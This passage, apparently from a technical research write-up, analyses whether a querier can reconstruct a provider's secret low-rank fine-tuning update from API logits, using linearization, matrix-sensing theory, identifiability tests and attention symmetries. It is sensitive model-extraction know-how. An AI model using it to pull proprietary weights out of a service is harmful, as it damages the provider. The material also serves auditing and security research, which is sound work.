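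To put the equations in standard form, stack the columns of ΔW into one long vector, vec(ΔW). The Kronecker product hᵀ ⊗ J is a row of n copies of J, the first multiplied by the first entry of h, the second by the second entry, and so on. A textbook identity says that JΔWh = (hᵀ ⊗ J) vec(ΔW), which gives

Δz(x) ≈ K(x) vec(ΔW), where K(x) = Σ_t h_t(x)ᵀ ⊗ J_t(x).

Stacking these equations for all the prompts gives one large system with a known coefficient matrix K.

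For a small example, let ΔW have rows (0.1, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.4). A one-token prompt has h = (1, 2), and the row of J for some logit is (3, −1). Then ΔWh is (0.5, 1), and the logit changes by 3 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.5. The querier sees only the 0.5, but knows the coefficients. If w₁₂ is the entry of ΔW in row 1 and column 2, and so on, the equation is

3w₁₁ − w₂₁ + 6w₁₂ − 2w₂₂ = 0.5.

With a longer prompt, a logit combines the adapter's effects at different positions. If h₁ = (1, 0) and h₂ = (0, 1), and the logit responds to the adapter's first output at position 1 and its second output at position 2, the equation is w₁₁ + w₂₂ = 0.5. We can't tell from this logit alone how much each position contributed.

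The coefficients for a single logit, arranged as an m by n matrix, are the gradient of that logit with respect to the adapted matrix. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (Zheng and Proutiere, 2026) derives the same product of Jacobian and input by the chain rule, and uses the linearization to choose better starting values for LoRA training. In that problem the training labels are known and the update is still to be chosen, whereas a querier observes the effects of a finished update.

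Ordinary training software can compute all of this. The logits depend on the network only through the final vector of the residual stream, so only that vector's entries need to be differentiated. For Llama 3 8B, this takes 4,096 backward passes per output position instead of about 128,000. Storing K would be harder, because for 32 output positions and a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix it has about 2.2 trillion entries, or nearly 9 terabytes at four bytes each. But most solution methods only need the product of K and a trial update, which software can compute directly by propagating the update forward through the base model.

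### Counting the equations

Each output position gives at most d independent equations, where d is the width of the residual stream, even if the model returns 128,000 logits. As in the last-layer attacks, this is because the logits lie in a subspace of at most d dimensions. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) proves that the same limit applies to probabilities. The base and adapted models share an output matrix, so Δz lies in that subspace too. The final normalization removes one more dimension to first order, because a small movement on the sphere of final vectors has no component along the radius. As Khilar notes, LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean, removes another. A model with d = 4,096 therefore gives at most 4,095 equations per position, or 4,094 with LayerNorm.

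A rank-16 update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 130,816 free parameters. Dividing by 4,096 gives just under 32, so the querier needs logits from at least 32 output positions. The normalization losses don't change this figure. Without the low-rank assumption, there would be about 16.8 million unknowns, and the minimum would be roughly 4,100 positions. Neither number is large in itself, because a service that returns logits with its output provides one position for each token it generates.

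But 32 positions usually won't be enough, and some sets of 32 can't be enough. As at the output layer, the vectors h_t from all the prompts together must span all 4,096 dimensions. So 32 prompts, each read at its last position, must contain at least 4,096 tokens in total, or 128 each on average.

The number of output positions the querier needs depends on the adapter's depth. No attention layer follows the last block's feed-forward layer, so with an adapter there, the logits at a position depend on only one h_t. The querier then needs 4,096 output positions, just as for an adapter on the output matrix. With an adapter in an earlier layer, one answer can contain the effects of many tokens, but these are useful as separate measurements only if the Jacobians J_t differ. If J_1 and J_2 are identical, the querier can learn only ΔW(h_1 + h_2) from the logits, not the separate effects at the two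 positions.

New prompts may also yield equations that partly repeat earlier ones. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) finds low-rank structure in logits collected over many token sequences, which is a reason to expect some redundancy. The paper studies the logits, not the coefficient matrix K, so it doesn't settle how much the equations overlap.

### When only one low-rank update fits

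Recovering a low-rank matrix from linear measurements is called matrix sensing. Li and colleagues point out that it is the same problem as LoRA applied to a single linear layer. Unusually, the solution can be unique even when there are far fewer equations than unknown entries in the matrix.

A matrix X is invisible if K vec(X) = 0, meaning that adding X to the update changes none of the predicted answers. Eldar, Needell and Plan (2011) show in *Unicity conditions for low-rank matrix recovery* that the predicted answers distinguish all updates of rank at most r if and only if no nonzero matrix of rank at most 2r is invisible. If two different updates of rank at most r give the same predicted answers, their difference is invisible and has rank at most 2r. Conversely, any nonzero invisible matrix X of rank at most 2r can be written as X₁ − X₂, where X₁ and X₂ are different updates of rank at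 most r that give the same predicted answers.

They found that 4nr − 4r² measurements with independent Gaussian coefficients are enough to distinguish all n by n matrices of rank r from one another. Recovering one fixed matrix takes only 2nr − r² + 1, one more than its number of free parameters. *Tight oracle bounds for low-rank matrix recovery* (Candès and Plan, 2010) proves that for any set of fewer than r(m + n − r) linear measurements, there are two different m by n matrices of rank at most r that give the same results.

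If a matrix is known to have low rank, its missing entries can sometimes be calculated from the known ones. Suppose the small update above is a 2 by 2 matrix of rank 1, and the measurements give three of its entries, with 0.1 in the top left and 0.2 in both neighbouring entries. In a rank-1 matrix of this size, the product of the entries is the same on both diagonals, so 0.1 × w₂₂ = 0.2 × 0.2 and the fourth entry must be 0.4. Shapiro, Xie and Zhang (2020), in *On characteristic rank for matrix and tensor completion*, contrast this pattern of known entries with one in which only the two diagonal entries are known. If those are 0.1 and 0.4, the other two can be any pair whose product is 0.04, such as 0.2 and 0.2 or 0.1 and 0.4.

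Three entries aren't always enough either. Suppose both left entries are 0 and the top right entry is 0.2. The second row, (0, w₂₂), is then a multiple of the first, (0, 0.2), for any value of w₂₂, so the three known entries don't determine the fourth. The same three queries therefore determine most rank-1 updates but not all of them. This is consistent with the condition of Eldar and colleagues, because the matrix with a 1 in the bottom right and zeros elsewhere has rank 1 and is invisible to these queries.

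Real architectures can violate the strict condition no matter how many prompts the querier sends. GPT-2's normalization discards the change made by adding the same row vector to every row of an attention output projection. That change has rank 1, so there is always an invisible low-rank matrix.

### Searching for the update

Even a unique solution can be hard to find, because finding the matrix of lowest rank that satisfies a set of linear equations is NP-hard in general. Recht, Fazel and Parrilo (2007), in *Guaranteed Minimum-Rank Solutions of Linear Matrix Equations via Nuclear Norm Minimization*, report that all known exact algorithms for the general problem take at least doubly exponential time. They instead study how to find the matrix that fits the equations and has the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. This problem is convex, so any local minimum is also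 a global one. The nuclear norm is the best convex lower bound on rank for matrices whose largest singular value is at most 1.

Minimizing the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) can give the wrong answer even when the low-rank solution is unique. *A Simplified Approach to Recovery Conditions for Low Rank Matrices* (2011) gives the exact condition for this method to recover every matrix of rank at most r. In every nonzero invisible matrix, meaning one that can be added to the update without changing the measured outputs, the r largest singular values must add up to less than all the others together. Suppose the only invisible matrices are multiples of one with singular values 5, 1 and 1. It has rank 3, so rank-1 solutions are unique. But suppose the true update is the negative of that matrix's largest singular component, so its only nonzero singular value is 5. Adding the invisible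 matrix cancels that component and leaves a matrix with singular values 1 and 1. The nuclear norm falls from 5 to 2, so the method returns an incorrect update of rank 2.

For large matrices, searching over the factors is usually more practical. An alternating method fixes A and solves for B, then fixes B and solves for A, and repeats. Solving for B is an ordinary least-squares problem with 65,536 unknowns in the running example. A manifold method moves within the set of rank-r matrices. One version takes a step that improves the fit, then keeps only the r largest singular values. Li and colleagues list both families, along with gradient descent on the factors, as the standard scalable methods.

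Gradient descent on the factors B and A usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the sum of their squared entries. *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima* (Jang, Lee and Ryu, 2024) uses the fact that, for a given product BA, the smallest possible value of half this sum is the product's nuclear norm. A querier who fits the factors with weight decay is therefore minimizing a nuclear-norm penalty with a cap on the rank.

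Jang and colleagues' main theorems are about training, but they also imply that a good fit does not prove recovery. Under the linearization, N examples with K outputs each always have a best-fitting update whose rank r satisfies r(r + 1)/2 ≤ KN. So if any update perfectly fits the 131,072 numbers from 32 positions, one of rank at most 511 does too. Jang and colleagues also prove that if r(r + 1)/2 exceeds KN for the chosen rank r, a slightly perturbed version of the training loss has no bad local minima. Here that requires a rank of at least 512. But a rank-512 update has about 3.9 million free parameters, thirty times the number of equations, so the search would end at one of many updates that fit. At rank 16, where the solution might be unique, the theorem does not guarantee that gradient descent will find it.

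### What the guarantees assume

The best-known guarantees use the restricted isometry property, which requires the measurements to approximately preserve the size of every low-rank matrix. In Recht and colleagues' version, the length of the answer vector must be between 1 − δ and 1 + δ times the matrix's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If this holds with δ below 1 for all matrices of rank at most 2r, only one matrix of rank at most r fits exact answers. If it holds with δ below 0.1 for all matrices of rank at most 5r, minimizing the nuclear norm finds that matrix.

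Recht and colleagues prove that several kinds of random measurements have the property with high probability, once their number reaches a constant times r(m + n) log(mn). Candès and Plan remove the logarithm, so the number of measurements needed is a constant multiple of the number of free parameters. They also show that if each measurement has an independent Gaussian error with variance σ², the total squared error of the recovered matrix is at most a constant times nrσ², where n is the larger dimension, or on the order of σ² per free parameter.

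*ROP* (Cai and Zhang, 2013) studies the most relevant random model, in which a matrix is recovered from measurements of the form βᵀΔWγ, where β and γ are random vectors. A single-token prompt gives measurements of this form, with a row of J as βᵀ and h as γ. Restricted isometry is a poor tool here because it would require on the order of mn measurements even for rank-1 matrices. Cai and Zhang replaced it with a condition on the average absolute size of the measurements, and proved that a constant times r(m + n) measurements is enough for the nuclear-norm method. In their simulations, 5r times the larger dimension was enough.

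| Case, for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix | Equations | Output positions at 4,096 each |
|---|---|---|
| Free parameters at rank 16 | 130,816 | 32 |
| One fixed rank-16 matrix, Gaussian measurements (Eldar and colleagues) | 130,817 | 32 |
| All rank-16 matrices at once, Gaussian measurements (Eldar and colleagues) | 261,120 | 64 |
| Nuclear-norm method, random rank-one measurements (Cai and Zhang's simulations) | 327,680 | 80 |
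| No assumption about rank | 16,777,216 | 4,096 |

The last column converts the counts into output positions only to give a sense of scale, since equations from a language model don't meet the theorems' assumptions. Cai and Zhang independently draw a new β and a new γ for every measurement. In a language model, all the equations from one output position share the same vectors h_t, and both J_t and h_t depend on the same prompt. If 80 single-token prompts gave 327,680 equations, they would still contain only 80 different vectors h, and the update's effect on the other 4,016 dimensions would stay unknown.

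A trained network's hidden vectors can also be far weaker in some directions than in others, as the dozen faint directions in GPT-2 Small showed, whereas Gaussian vectors are spread evenly in all directions. The querier can't choose better vectors, because a service accepts only tokens. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* builds rank-one measurements of an attention matrix, but it does so by feeding chosen vectors directly into the layer.

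Structured measurements can do much worse than Gaussian ones. Cai and Zhang give the example of a rank-1 matrix with a single nonzero row, measured by reading individual entries at random positions. Every entry outside that row is zero and gives no information about the row, so the matrix can't be recovered unless the sample includes the whole row. Each Gaussian measurement of the same matrix would depend on all its nonzero entries.

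Recht and colleagues note that checking the restricted isometry condition is at least as hard as solving the rank problem itself. After computing K for a set of prompts, the querier therefore needs a weaker test that a computer can run.

### A test using the tangent space

Such a test checks only whether other updates close to the true one would give the same answers. Rothenberg (1971), in *Identification in Parametric Models*, proved that, under weak regularity conditions, a parameter is locally identifiable exactly when its information matrix is nonsingular. The information matrix measures how much the distribution of the data changes when the parameters change slightly. If the answers have independent Gaussian errors of variance σ², this matrix equals DᵀD/σ², where D contains the derivatives of the predicted answers with respect to the parameters, so it is nonsingular when D has full column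 rank. Chen, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2014), in *Local Identification of Nonparametric and Semiparametric Models*, describe a full-rank derivative matrix as the classical sufficient condition for local identification.

For an adapter, take the entries of B and A as parameters. Ignoring the constant α/r, the first-order changes (dB)A + B(dA) make up the tangent space of the rank-r matrices at ΔW, meaning the directions in which ΔW can start to move while keeping its rank. The derivative matrix is

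D = K [Aᵀ ⊗ I, I ⊗ B],

which, apart from the order of the two blocks, is the matrix that Zheng and Proutiere call the LoRA Jacobian. Factor symmetry keeps it from having full column rank, so the relevant target is r(m + n − r), the dimension of the tangent space. If D reaches this rank, no nonzero matrix in the tangent space is invisible, and ΔW is the only update of its rank in some neighbourhood that fits exact answers.

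Shapiro, Xie and Zhang (2018) derived this condition in *Matrix completion with deterministic pattern* for measurements of a fixed set of matrix entries, without assuming random selection. Equivalently, a matrix H lies in the tangent space exactly when it maps every vector perpendicular to the row space of ΔW into the column space of ΔW.

In the 2 by 2 example, the invisible matrix has a 1 in the bottom right and zeros elsewhere. The true update's column space and row space are both spanned by (1, 2). The vector (2, −1) is perpendicular to the row space, and the invisible matrix maps it to (0, −1), which isn't a multiple of (1, 2), so the update passes the test. For the update with rows (0, 0.2) and (0, 0.4), the vectors perpendicular to the row space are multiples of (1, 0). The invisible matrix maps these to zero, so it is in the tangent space and the update fails the test.

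D depends on B and A, which the querier doesn't know. But for a fixed set of measurements and a fixed rank, either almost every matrix passes the test or none does. Shapiro and colleagues prove this for measurements of entries. It holds for any K because the determinants that decide the rank of D are polynomials in the entries of B and A, and a polynomial that isn't zero everywhere is nonzero almost everywhere. The querier can therefore draw B and A at random, build D from the public base and compute its rank before sending any queries. This is a large but ordinary computation for the rank-16 example with 32 output positions, where D has 131,072 rows and columns and takes about 69 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. A trained update could still be one of the rare exceptions, like the update with two zeros above.

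The test also detects ambiguities built into the architecture. For a rank-16 adapter on GPT-2 Small's 768 by 768 attention output projection, the target rank is 24,320. GPT-2's normalization discards changes along 16 dimensions of the tangent space of almost every rank-16 update, so D's rank is at most 24,304, whatever the prompts.

Passing the test rules out nearby alternatives but not distant ones. Suppose the querier learns that the 2 by 2 update has w₁₂ = 0.2, w₂₁ = 0.2 and w₁₁ − w₂₂ = −0.3. The true update, with rows (0.1, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.4), fits these values, but so does another rank-1 matrix, with rows (−0.4, 0.2) and (0.2, −0.1). No other rank-1 matrix fits, so both solutions are locally unique. One more measurement, such as w₁₁ on its own, would show which is correct. Shapiro and colleagues say that general necessary and sufficient conditions for global uniqueness may be out of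 reach for matrix completion, so in practice the querier would use extra equations and check the solution on new prompts.

*Rothenberg (1971)*, a set of online notes on Rothenberg's paper, lists the requirement that the information matrix have constant rank near the true parameter. Without constant rank, a parameter can fail the test and still be identifiable. For example, if the answer is θ³ and the true θ is 0, an exact answer determines θ even though the derivative there is zero. But an error of 0.001 in the answer can then mean an error of 0.1 in θ. Shapiro and colleagues similarly find that when the tangent-space condition fails, some nearby matrices of the same rank give answers that differ very little compared with the distance between the matrices. When this happens, the update is unstable to estimate even if it is unique.

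### Weak directions and noise

Even when D has full rank, small errors in the answers can cause large errors in the estimated update. The singular values of D, written in perpendicular unit directions of the tangent space, determine how large. If a direction has singular value s, moving the update by 1 along it changes the answers by s, so an error of ε in the matching combination of answers becomes an error of ε/s in the estimate along that direction. With singular values of 1 and 0.01 and an answer error of 0.001, the estimate is off by 0.001 in the first direction and 0.1 in the second. The ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value, here 100, is the condition number.

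When a direction is weak in both h and J, the two weaknesses multiply. For single-token inputs, Zheng and Proutiere write KᵀK as a sum of Kronecker products, each with one factor from the hidden vectors and one from the Jacobians, and then approximate the sum by a single Kronecker product, a method called K-FAC. The eigenvalues of a Kronecker product are all the products of one eigenvalue from each factor. If the hidden vectors and the Jacobians each have a strong direction of strength 1 and a weak one of strength 0.01, the four combinations have singular values of 1, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.0001. For prompts with many tokens, the approximation drops or pools the interactions between positions, so it is only a rough guide to how K will behave.

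Low rank can help here. Suppose these four combinations measure the four entries of the small update, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, and each answer has an error of up to 0.0001. The first entry is then accurate to 0.0001 and the next two to 0.01, but the direct measurement of the fourth could be off by 1. Because the update has rank 1, the fourth entry can instead be calculated as the product of the middle two divided by the first, with an error of at most about 0.04. If the first entry were 0.001 instead of 0.1, the division would magnify the errors a hundred times more, and the advantage would mostly disappear. The relevant singular values are therefore those of D at the update in question, since those of K alone can make the problem look harder than it is.

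*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of quantity, the condition number of a matrix called the neural tangent kernel, to predict before training how well LoRA will perform. The nonzero eigenvalues of this kernel are the squares of the derivative matrix's nonzero singular values. If the same weak directions slow down training, a fine-tuned update may contain little along them, which would make the querier's task easier.

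Zheng and Proutiere show that, for full fine-tuning in the linear regime with squared loss, gradient descent ends at the smallest update that achieves the best fit. This update has no component in directions that don't affect the outputs on the training prompts. LoRA doesn't guarantee this. Its A matrix starts at random and, as Zhu and colleagues found, keeps much of its initialization, so the update can respond to weak directions of h that had little to do with training. Zheng and Proutiere also warn that LoRA can use some of its rank on directions that barely affect the predictions. Those parts of the update would be hard to recover by querying the model.

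When measurements are noisy, Shapiro and colleagues recommend searching for the best approximate fit at low rank instead of the lowest-rank exact fit. Suppose all four entries of the 2 by 2 update are measured and the last comes back as 0.41 instead of 0.4. No rank-1 matrix fits these numbers exactly, so a search for the lowest-rank exact fit returns a rank-2 matrix. Shapiro and colleagues show that this is typical when there are more equations than free parameters, since an arbitrarily small error can rule out an exact fit at the true rank.

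More prompts improve the estimate slowly. Repeating the same equations four times with independent errors halves the estimate's error. Estimating a direction of strength 0.01 as accurately as one of strength 1 would take 10,000 times as much data of the same kind. If the service always returns the same rounded answer to a prompt, sending that prompt again doesn't help. It is better to look for prompts that produce large components in the weak directions. Because K depends only on the base model, the querier can screen millions of candidates without querying the service, then send it only the most informative.

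If the querier finds no suitable prompts, they can penalize the size of the update or leave the weakest directions out of the fit. Either choice keeps noise from producing huge false entries, but it also sets the estimated components in those directions close to zero, whatever their true values. The resulting model may still match the target's logits closely on prompts like those already used.

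## Can changes in several matrices or layers be told apart?

The equations so far had one unknown update, but a real adapter usually contains many. Hu and colleagues adapted the query and value matrices in all 96 of GPT-3's blocks, which makes 192 updates. *Behaviorally Effective LoRA Writes Are Sparse and Structured* (2026) describes experiments on two 3-billion-parameter models with adapters in only the last four layers, on the query matrix, the attention output projection and the feed-forward layer's second matrix (the down projection). The logits show only the combined effect of all these updates, so the querier has to work out which part came from which matrix.

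### One system for all the updates

Number the adapted matrices from 1 to s. To first order, their effects add up:

Δz(x) ≈ Σ_l Σ_t J_{l,t}(x) ΔW_l h_{l,t}(x) = Σ_l K_l(x) vec(ΔW_l).

Every J and h again comes from the base model. An early adapter changes the vectors that enter later adapted matrices, but this affects a later update's contribution only through a product of two updates. The linearization drops this second-order term.

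Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, each with four square attention matrices of width 4,096. Rank-16 adapters on all 128 matrices would have 128 × 130,816 = 16,744,448 unknowns. Each output position gives 4,096 equations, so the querier needs at least 4,088 positions, almost as many as for one matrix of this size with no limit on its rank.

The last block raises the minimum number of output positions slightly. As shown earlier, a matrix with no attention layer after it needs as many output positions as its input has entries, which is 4,096 for the last output projection. The increase is much larger when the adapters sit only in the last four layers. For Llama 3.2 3B, one of the two models in those experiments, rank-16 updates to the three chosen matrices would have about 1.5 million unknowns, so counting unknowns alone would give a minimum of about 490 positions. But the last down projection has 8,192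 input entries, so at least 8,192 positions are needed.

Signal-processing researchers call this kind of problem demixing. *Painless Breakups* (Strohmer and Wei, 2017) studies how to recover s low-rank matrices from one set of measurements of their combined effect. For n by n matrices of rank r, it gives a minimum of sr(2n − r) measurements. In simulations with random Gaussian measurements of up to seven 50 by 50 matrices of rank 5, the faster of the paper's two algorithms succeeded with about 3.3 times that minimum.

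Their guarantees also require that the effects of different low-rank matrices never come close to cancelling. For exact answers, the uniqueness condition of Eldar and colleagues extends directly to several matrices. The answers distinguish all collections of updates, each of rank at most r, if and only if no collection of matrices X₁, …, X_s, each of rank at most 2r and not all zero, has effects that add up to zero. For example, if K₁ and K₂ are identical, X₂ = −X₁ cancels any X₁, so the querier can learn only the sum of the two updates. Random measurements make such cancellations unlikely, but some are built into transformers.

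### When only a product is visible

The simplest case is two linear layers in sequence, with adapted matrices W₁ and W₂ and nothing between them. The output depends only on W₂W₁, so replacing W₁ with GW₁ and W₂ with W₂G⁻¹ leaves it unchanged for any invertible G. The algebra is the same as for factor symmetry, but here G changes the updates themselves, not just how they are stored.

Knowing the rank rules out most choices of G, but not all, because most would need updates of high rank. If the updates are B₁A₁ and B₂A₂, the remaining choices include G = I + B₁CA₂, where C is any r by r matrix that leaves G invertible. The columns of GW₁ − W₁ are then combinations of B₁'s columns, and the rows of W₂G⁻¹ − W₂ are combinations of A₂'s rows, so both updates still have rank at most r.

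An attention head contains two such products. The score between positions i and j is the dot product of the query W_Qh_i and the key W_Kh_j:

(W_Qh_i)ᵀ(W_Kh_j) = h_iᵀ W_QᵀW_K h_j.

The scores therefore depend only on W_QᵀW_K. The other product combines the value matrix, which computes what each position passes on, with the head's part of the output projection. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) shows that each head's two products characterize a standard multi-head attention layer, up to the order of the heads.

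Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, counts the resulting freedom. A head of width D has D² free parameters in its query-key product, or 16,384 for a width of 128. If both matrices have adapters, the changes that preserve low rank have the form

G = I + B_Q C B_Kᵀ,

with GW_Q as the new query matrix and (G⁻¹)ᵀW_K as the new key matrix. This restriction to low rank is a short derivation, not one of Morrow's theorems. C has r² entries, so at rank 16 a head with its own pair of adapters has 256 undetermined numbers.

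For a small example, let the base query and key matrices both be the 2 by 2 identity. The provider's adapters double the first output of the query matrix and the second output of the key matrix:

W_Q = [[2, 0], [0, 1]] and W_K = [[1, 0], [0, 2]],

where each inner bracket is a row. The score matrix W_QᵀW_K has 2 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Now pick any number c and use

W_Q = [[2, c], [0, 1]] and W_K = [[1, 0], [−c, 2]].

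The top left entry of the new score matrix is 2 × 1 + 0 × (−c) = 2, the bottom left is c × 1 + 1 × (−c) = 0, and the other two are also unchanged. The updates are now [[1, c], [0, 0]] and [[0, 0], [−c, 1]], which both have rank 1 for every c. Even unlimited exact queries can't determine c. A fit that penalizes large updates would choose c = 0, but the provider's training might have produced any value of c.

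In this example, the querier might not be able to tell which matrix the provider adapted. Changing only the query matrix to [[2, 0], [0, 1]] gives the same scores as making that change only to the key matrix. This swap usually fails in real heads because their matrices are wide. A base query matrix with 128 rows and 4,096 columns responds to only 128 of the 4,096 input directions. A query adapter usually adds new directions, and no change to the key matrix can make the query side respond to them.

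The ambiguity also appears in the linearized system, where Morrow shows that the first-order change in the product is zero along D² directions per head. A straight step in one of these directions still changes the product at second order, but the product stays exactly constant along the curved family above.

### Layouts that avoid the problem

This freedom disappears if the provider adapts only the query matrix. When the rows of the public key matrix W_K are linearly independent, the score matrix M = W_QᵀW_K determines the query matrix, because W_Qᵀ is M times the pseudoinverse of W_K. In the example, the key matrix is the identity and the score matrix is diagonal with entries 2 and 1, so the query matrix must be [[2, 0], [0, 1]].

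Adapting the query and value matrices, as Hu and colleagues did, avoids both ambiguities because it changes only one matrix in each product. The layout with query, output and down projections also avoids them. Adapting all four attention matrices, or every matrix in the block, changes both matrices in each product.

### What normally breaks the freedom

LoRA usually puts a single adapter on the combined query matrix of all the heads. In the Llama 2 7B example, B has 4,096 rows, 128 for each of the 32 heads, and all the heads share the same A. The scores of different heads never mix, so G must consist of 32 separate blocks, one per head. Changing one block would add a change confined to that head. B's 16 columns run through all the heads, so they normally can't produce such a change unless the rank increases. For square matrices and factors in general position, with at least three heads and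 a rank no larger than the head width, a tangent-space calculation shows that the blocks can't change without raising the rank, at least near the true update. The same calculation applies to the value matrix and the output projection.

Rotary position encoding restricts the query-key product even within a single head. This encoding, mentioned earlier for Llama models, rotates the entries of each query and key in pairs according to the token's position. The score becomes h_iᵀW_QᵀRW_Kh_j, where the rotation R depends on the distance between the tokens, so the same G has to preserve the score at every distance. Morrow shows that this leaves G with D free parameters instead of D², one rotation and one scaling for each of the D/2 pairs. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under mild conditions on the weights, two rotary attention layers compute the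 same function only if they differ by some combination of these changes, the value-output freedom and a reordering of the heads. The theorem covers a single layer on arbitrary inputs, and the question is still open for deep softmax attention networks.

In the 2 by 2 example, c can be determined from two tokens whose positions differ by a quarter turn. With R = [[0, −1], [1, 0]], the original matrices give the score matrix [[0, −4], [1, 0]], while c = 1 gives [[2, −4], [2, −2]].

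Rotary encoding doesn't affect the value-output product. The head only takes a weighted average over positions between applying the value and output matrices, so the output matrix can undo any invertible change to the values. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which describes a method for storing weights at lower precision, uses rotations of the values to make the weights easier to round. It doesn't use query-key rotations because rotary encoding allows too few of them to be useful.

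In some models, several query heads also share one key head and one value head, which ties their changes together. For Llama 2 70B, with 64 query heads and 8 key heads of width 128, this reduces Morrow's count of query-key freedom from 1,048,576 parameters per layer to 131,072. Adding the rotary restriction reduces it to 1,024.

In a feed-forward layer, the activation function between the two matrices removes most of the freedom to change both without changing the layer's output. ReLU still allows each neuron to be rescaled as described earlier, but tanh, as Zhao and colleagues note, allows only a change of sign.

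| Both matrices adapted | What comes between them | Continuous freedom left by the architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear layers of width 128 | Nothing | 16,384 |
| Query and key, one head of width 128 | Dot product | 16,384 |
| Query and key with rotary encoding, same head | Dot product after rotation | 128 |
| Value and output, same head | Weighted average over positions | 16,384 |
| Feed-forward matrices | ReLU | 1 per neuron |
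| Feed-forward matrices | Tanh | 0 |

These counts are for unrestricted changes to both matrices. A limit on rank rules out most or all of the changes counted. Reordering neurons or heads is also possible in principle, but swapping two heads of width 128 would normally require an update of far higher rank than 16.

Two layers can act as a linear pair even with an activation function between them. In *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) point out that ReLU and GELU (the activation in GPT-2) both satisfy σ(x) − σ(−x) = x. Two neurons with opposite incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights can therefore pass a signal through the layer unchanged. When they trained a small GELU network to reproduce images, many of its first-layer neurons formed such pairs.

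Allowing a higher rank than the updates have can also bring back some of the freedom. Suppose both updates in a ReLU layer have rank 15 and the querier allows rank 16. Doubling one neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights adds a rank-1 change to each matrix. The new updates stay within the limit and still fit every answer. The querier could rescale any other neuron instead. A search for the lowest rank that fits would normally reject these alternatives, but a fit at a fixed rank of 16 would not.

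### Prompts that separate the matrices

If the service accepts a one-token prompt and adds nothing before it, the token can attend only to itself. The softmax over one score is always 1, so changes to the query and key matrices have no effect at any layer. One-token prompts therefore show only the effects of the value, output and feed-forward updates. The querier can study those first, then use longer prompts to study the query and key updates.

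The one-token test has a drawback for the value and output matrices. With a single token, every head attends only to that token, so the heads' outputs combine into W_OW_Vh, where W_V and W_O are now the full matrices. The heads can no longer be separated, and G is no longer restricted to one block per head. At rank 16, the 256-parameter ambiguity returns for each layer with adapters on both matrices. To remove it, the querier needs longer prompts on which the heads attend to different positions. Services that insert a start marker or a system prompt before every query don't allow the one-token test.

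### Why neighbouring layers may be hard to separate

Two updates whose effects differ in principle can be almost impossible to tell apart in practice. Shahverdi and colleagues note that skip connections, the additions that build up the residual stream, make networks less identifiable by creating dependencies between layers. In a transformer, if layer 11 changes the residual stream only slightly, layers 11 and 12 read similar vectors. A change to the stream just before layer 12 then also has nearly the same effect on the logits as the same change just after layer 12.

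For a small example, suppose layers 11 and 12 each have a single unknown number, w₁ and w₂, with true values 0.1 and 0.2. Two prompts give the equations

w₁ + 0.98w₂ = 0.296 and w₁ + 1.02w₂ = 0.304.

If the answers are exact, their difference is 0.04w₂ = 0.008, so w₂ = 0.2. But if the service rounds to two decimal places, both answers are 0.30. The querier then concludes that w₂ = 0 and w₁ = 0.3, which gets the total right but attributes the whole change to layer 11. A fit that penalizes squared size would instead assign roughly 0.15 to each layer.

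The usual LoRA targets have less in common than the matrices in this example, because none of them both reads from the stream and writes to it. Query, key, value and first feed-forward matrices in neighbouring layers read similar vectors, but their outputs go into computations specific to each layer. The attention output projection and the down projection write to the shared stream, but they read from their own layer's heads or neurons. Rank-1 updates to the down projections in layers 11 and 12, with the same output direction but opposite signs, nearly cancel if the weighted sum of neuron activations used by one closely matches the weighted sum used by the other on every token. Such a match seems plausible because both layers compute their activations from similar streams, but the architecture doesn't guarantee it.

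*Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (2024) measures how closely the Jacobians of different blocks align by testing whether the singular vectors of one block's Jacobian nearly diagonalize another's. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) reports exact Jacobians at every sub-layer boundary for 1,000 samples, in models that include Llama 3.1 8B. In that model, the eigenvalues of the average Jacobian spread widely in early layers, contract in the middle and spread again near the end. These Jacobians describe how one block transforms the stream, but to separate two updates, the querier also needs to know how the rest of the network carries each change to the logits and which inputs reach each matrix. The difficulty of separating neighbouring updates is therefore inferred rather than measured.

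Anyone with a public model could test whether updates in adjacent layers can be told apart. They could put a known rank-16 update in one layer, compute its first-order effect on the logits for a large set of prompts, and find the rank-16 update in the next layer that best reproduces this effect. They could then compare the effects of the two updates on new prompts. If the second update explains 99 per cent of the squared effect of the first, the querier has only the remaining 1 per cent to tell the layers apart. Repeating the fit with a more distant layer would show whether the effects are similar because the layers are close in depth. A stricter test would place the derivative matrices D₁ and D₂ of the two updates side by side and compute the smallest singular values of the combined matrix, which correspond to the combinations of changes that come closest to cancelling.

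### Working out which layers changed

So far the querier has known which matrices the provider adapted. Without that information, the querier can still search for the adapted matrix if there is only one. Llama 3 8B has 32 blocks with seven large matrices each, or 224 candidates. The querier can fit a low-rank update to each candidate in turn, using more equations than unknowns, and keep the one that best predicts answers left out of the fit. If neighbouring layers are hard to separate, several candidates will predict these answers almost equally well, and the querier will learn roughly how deep the adapter is but not its exact layer.

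Trying every combination of matrices quickly becomes impractical when several were adapted, since there are about 102 million ways to choose 4 of the 224. The alternative is to fit updates to all the matrices jointly and look for those close to zero. But noise and size penalties can move part of an update into a layer the provider never changed, as the two-number example shows.

In the available experiments on real adapters, Yao and colleagues train classifiers on summary statistics of the output differences, such as their size and spread, which is a cruder method than solving for the weights. They list the set of adapted layers or modules among the properties an auditor might infer, but they report accuracies only for the type of adaptation and its approximate rank. In one diagnostic test on Llama 3.1 8B with one-token answers, the classifier identified the type correctly in all 36 cases.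 The options included LoRA and ordinary fine-tuning of the top layers, which differ in the kind of change as well as its location, so the result doesn't show that location alone can be detected.

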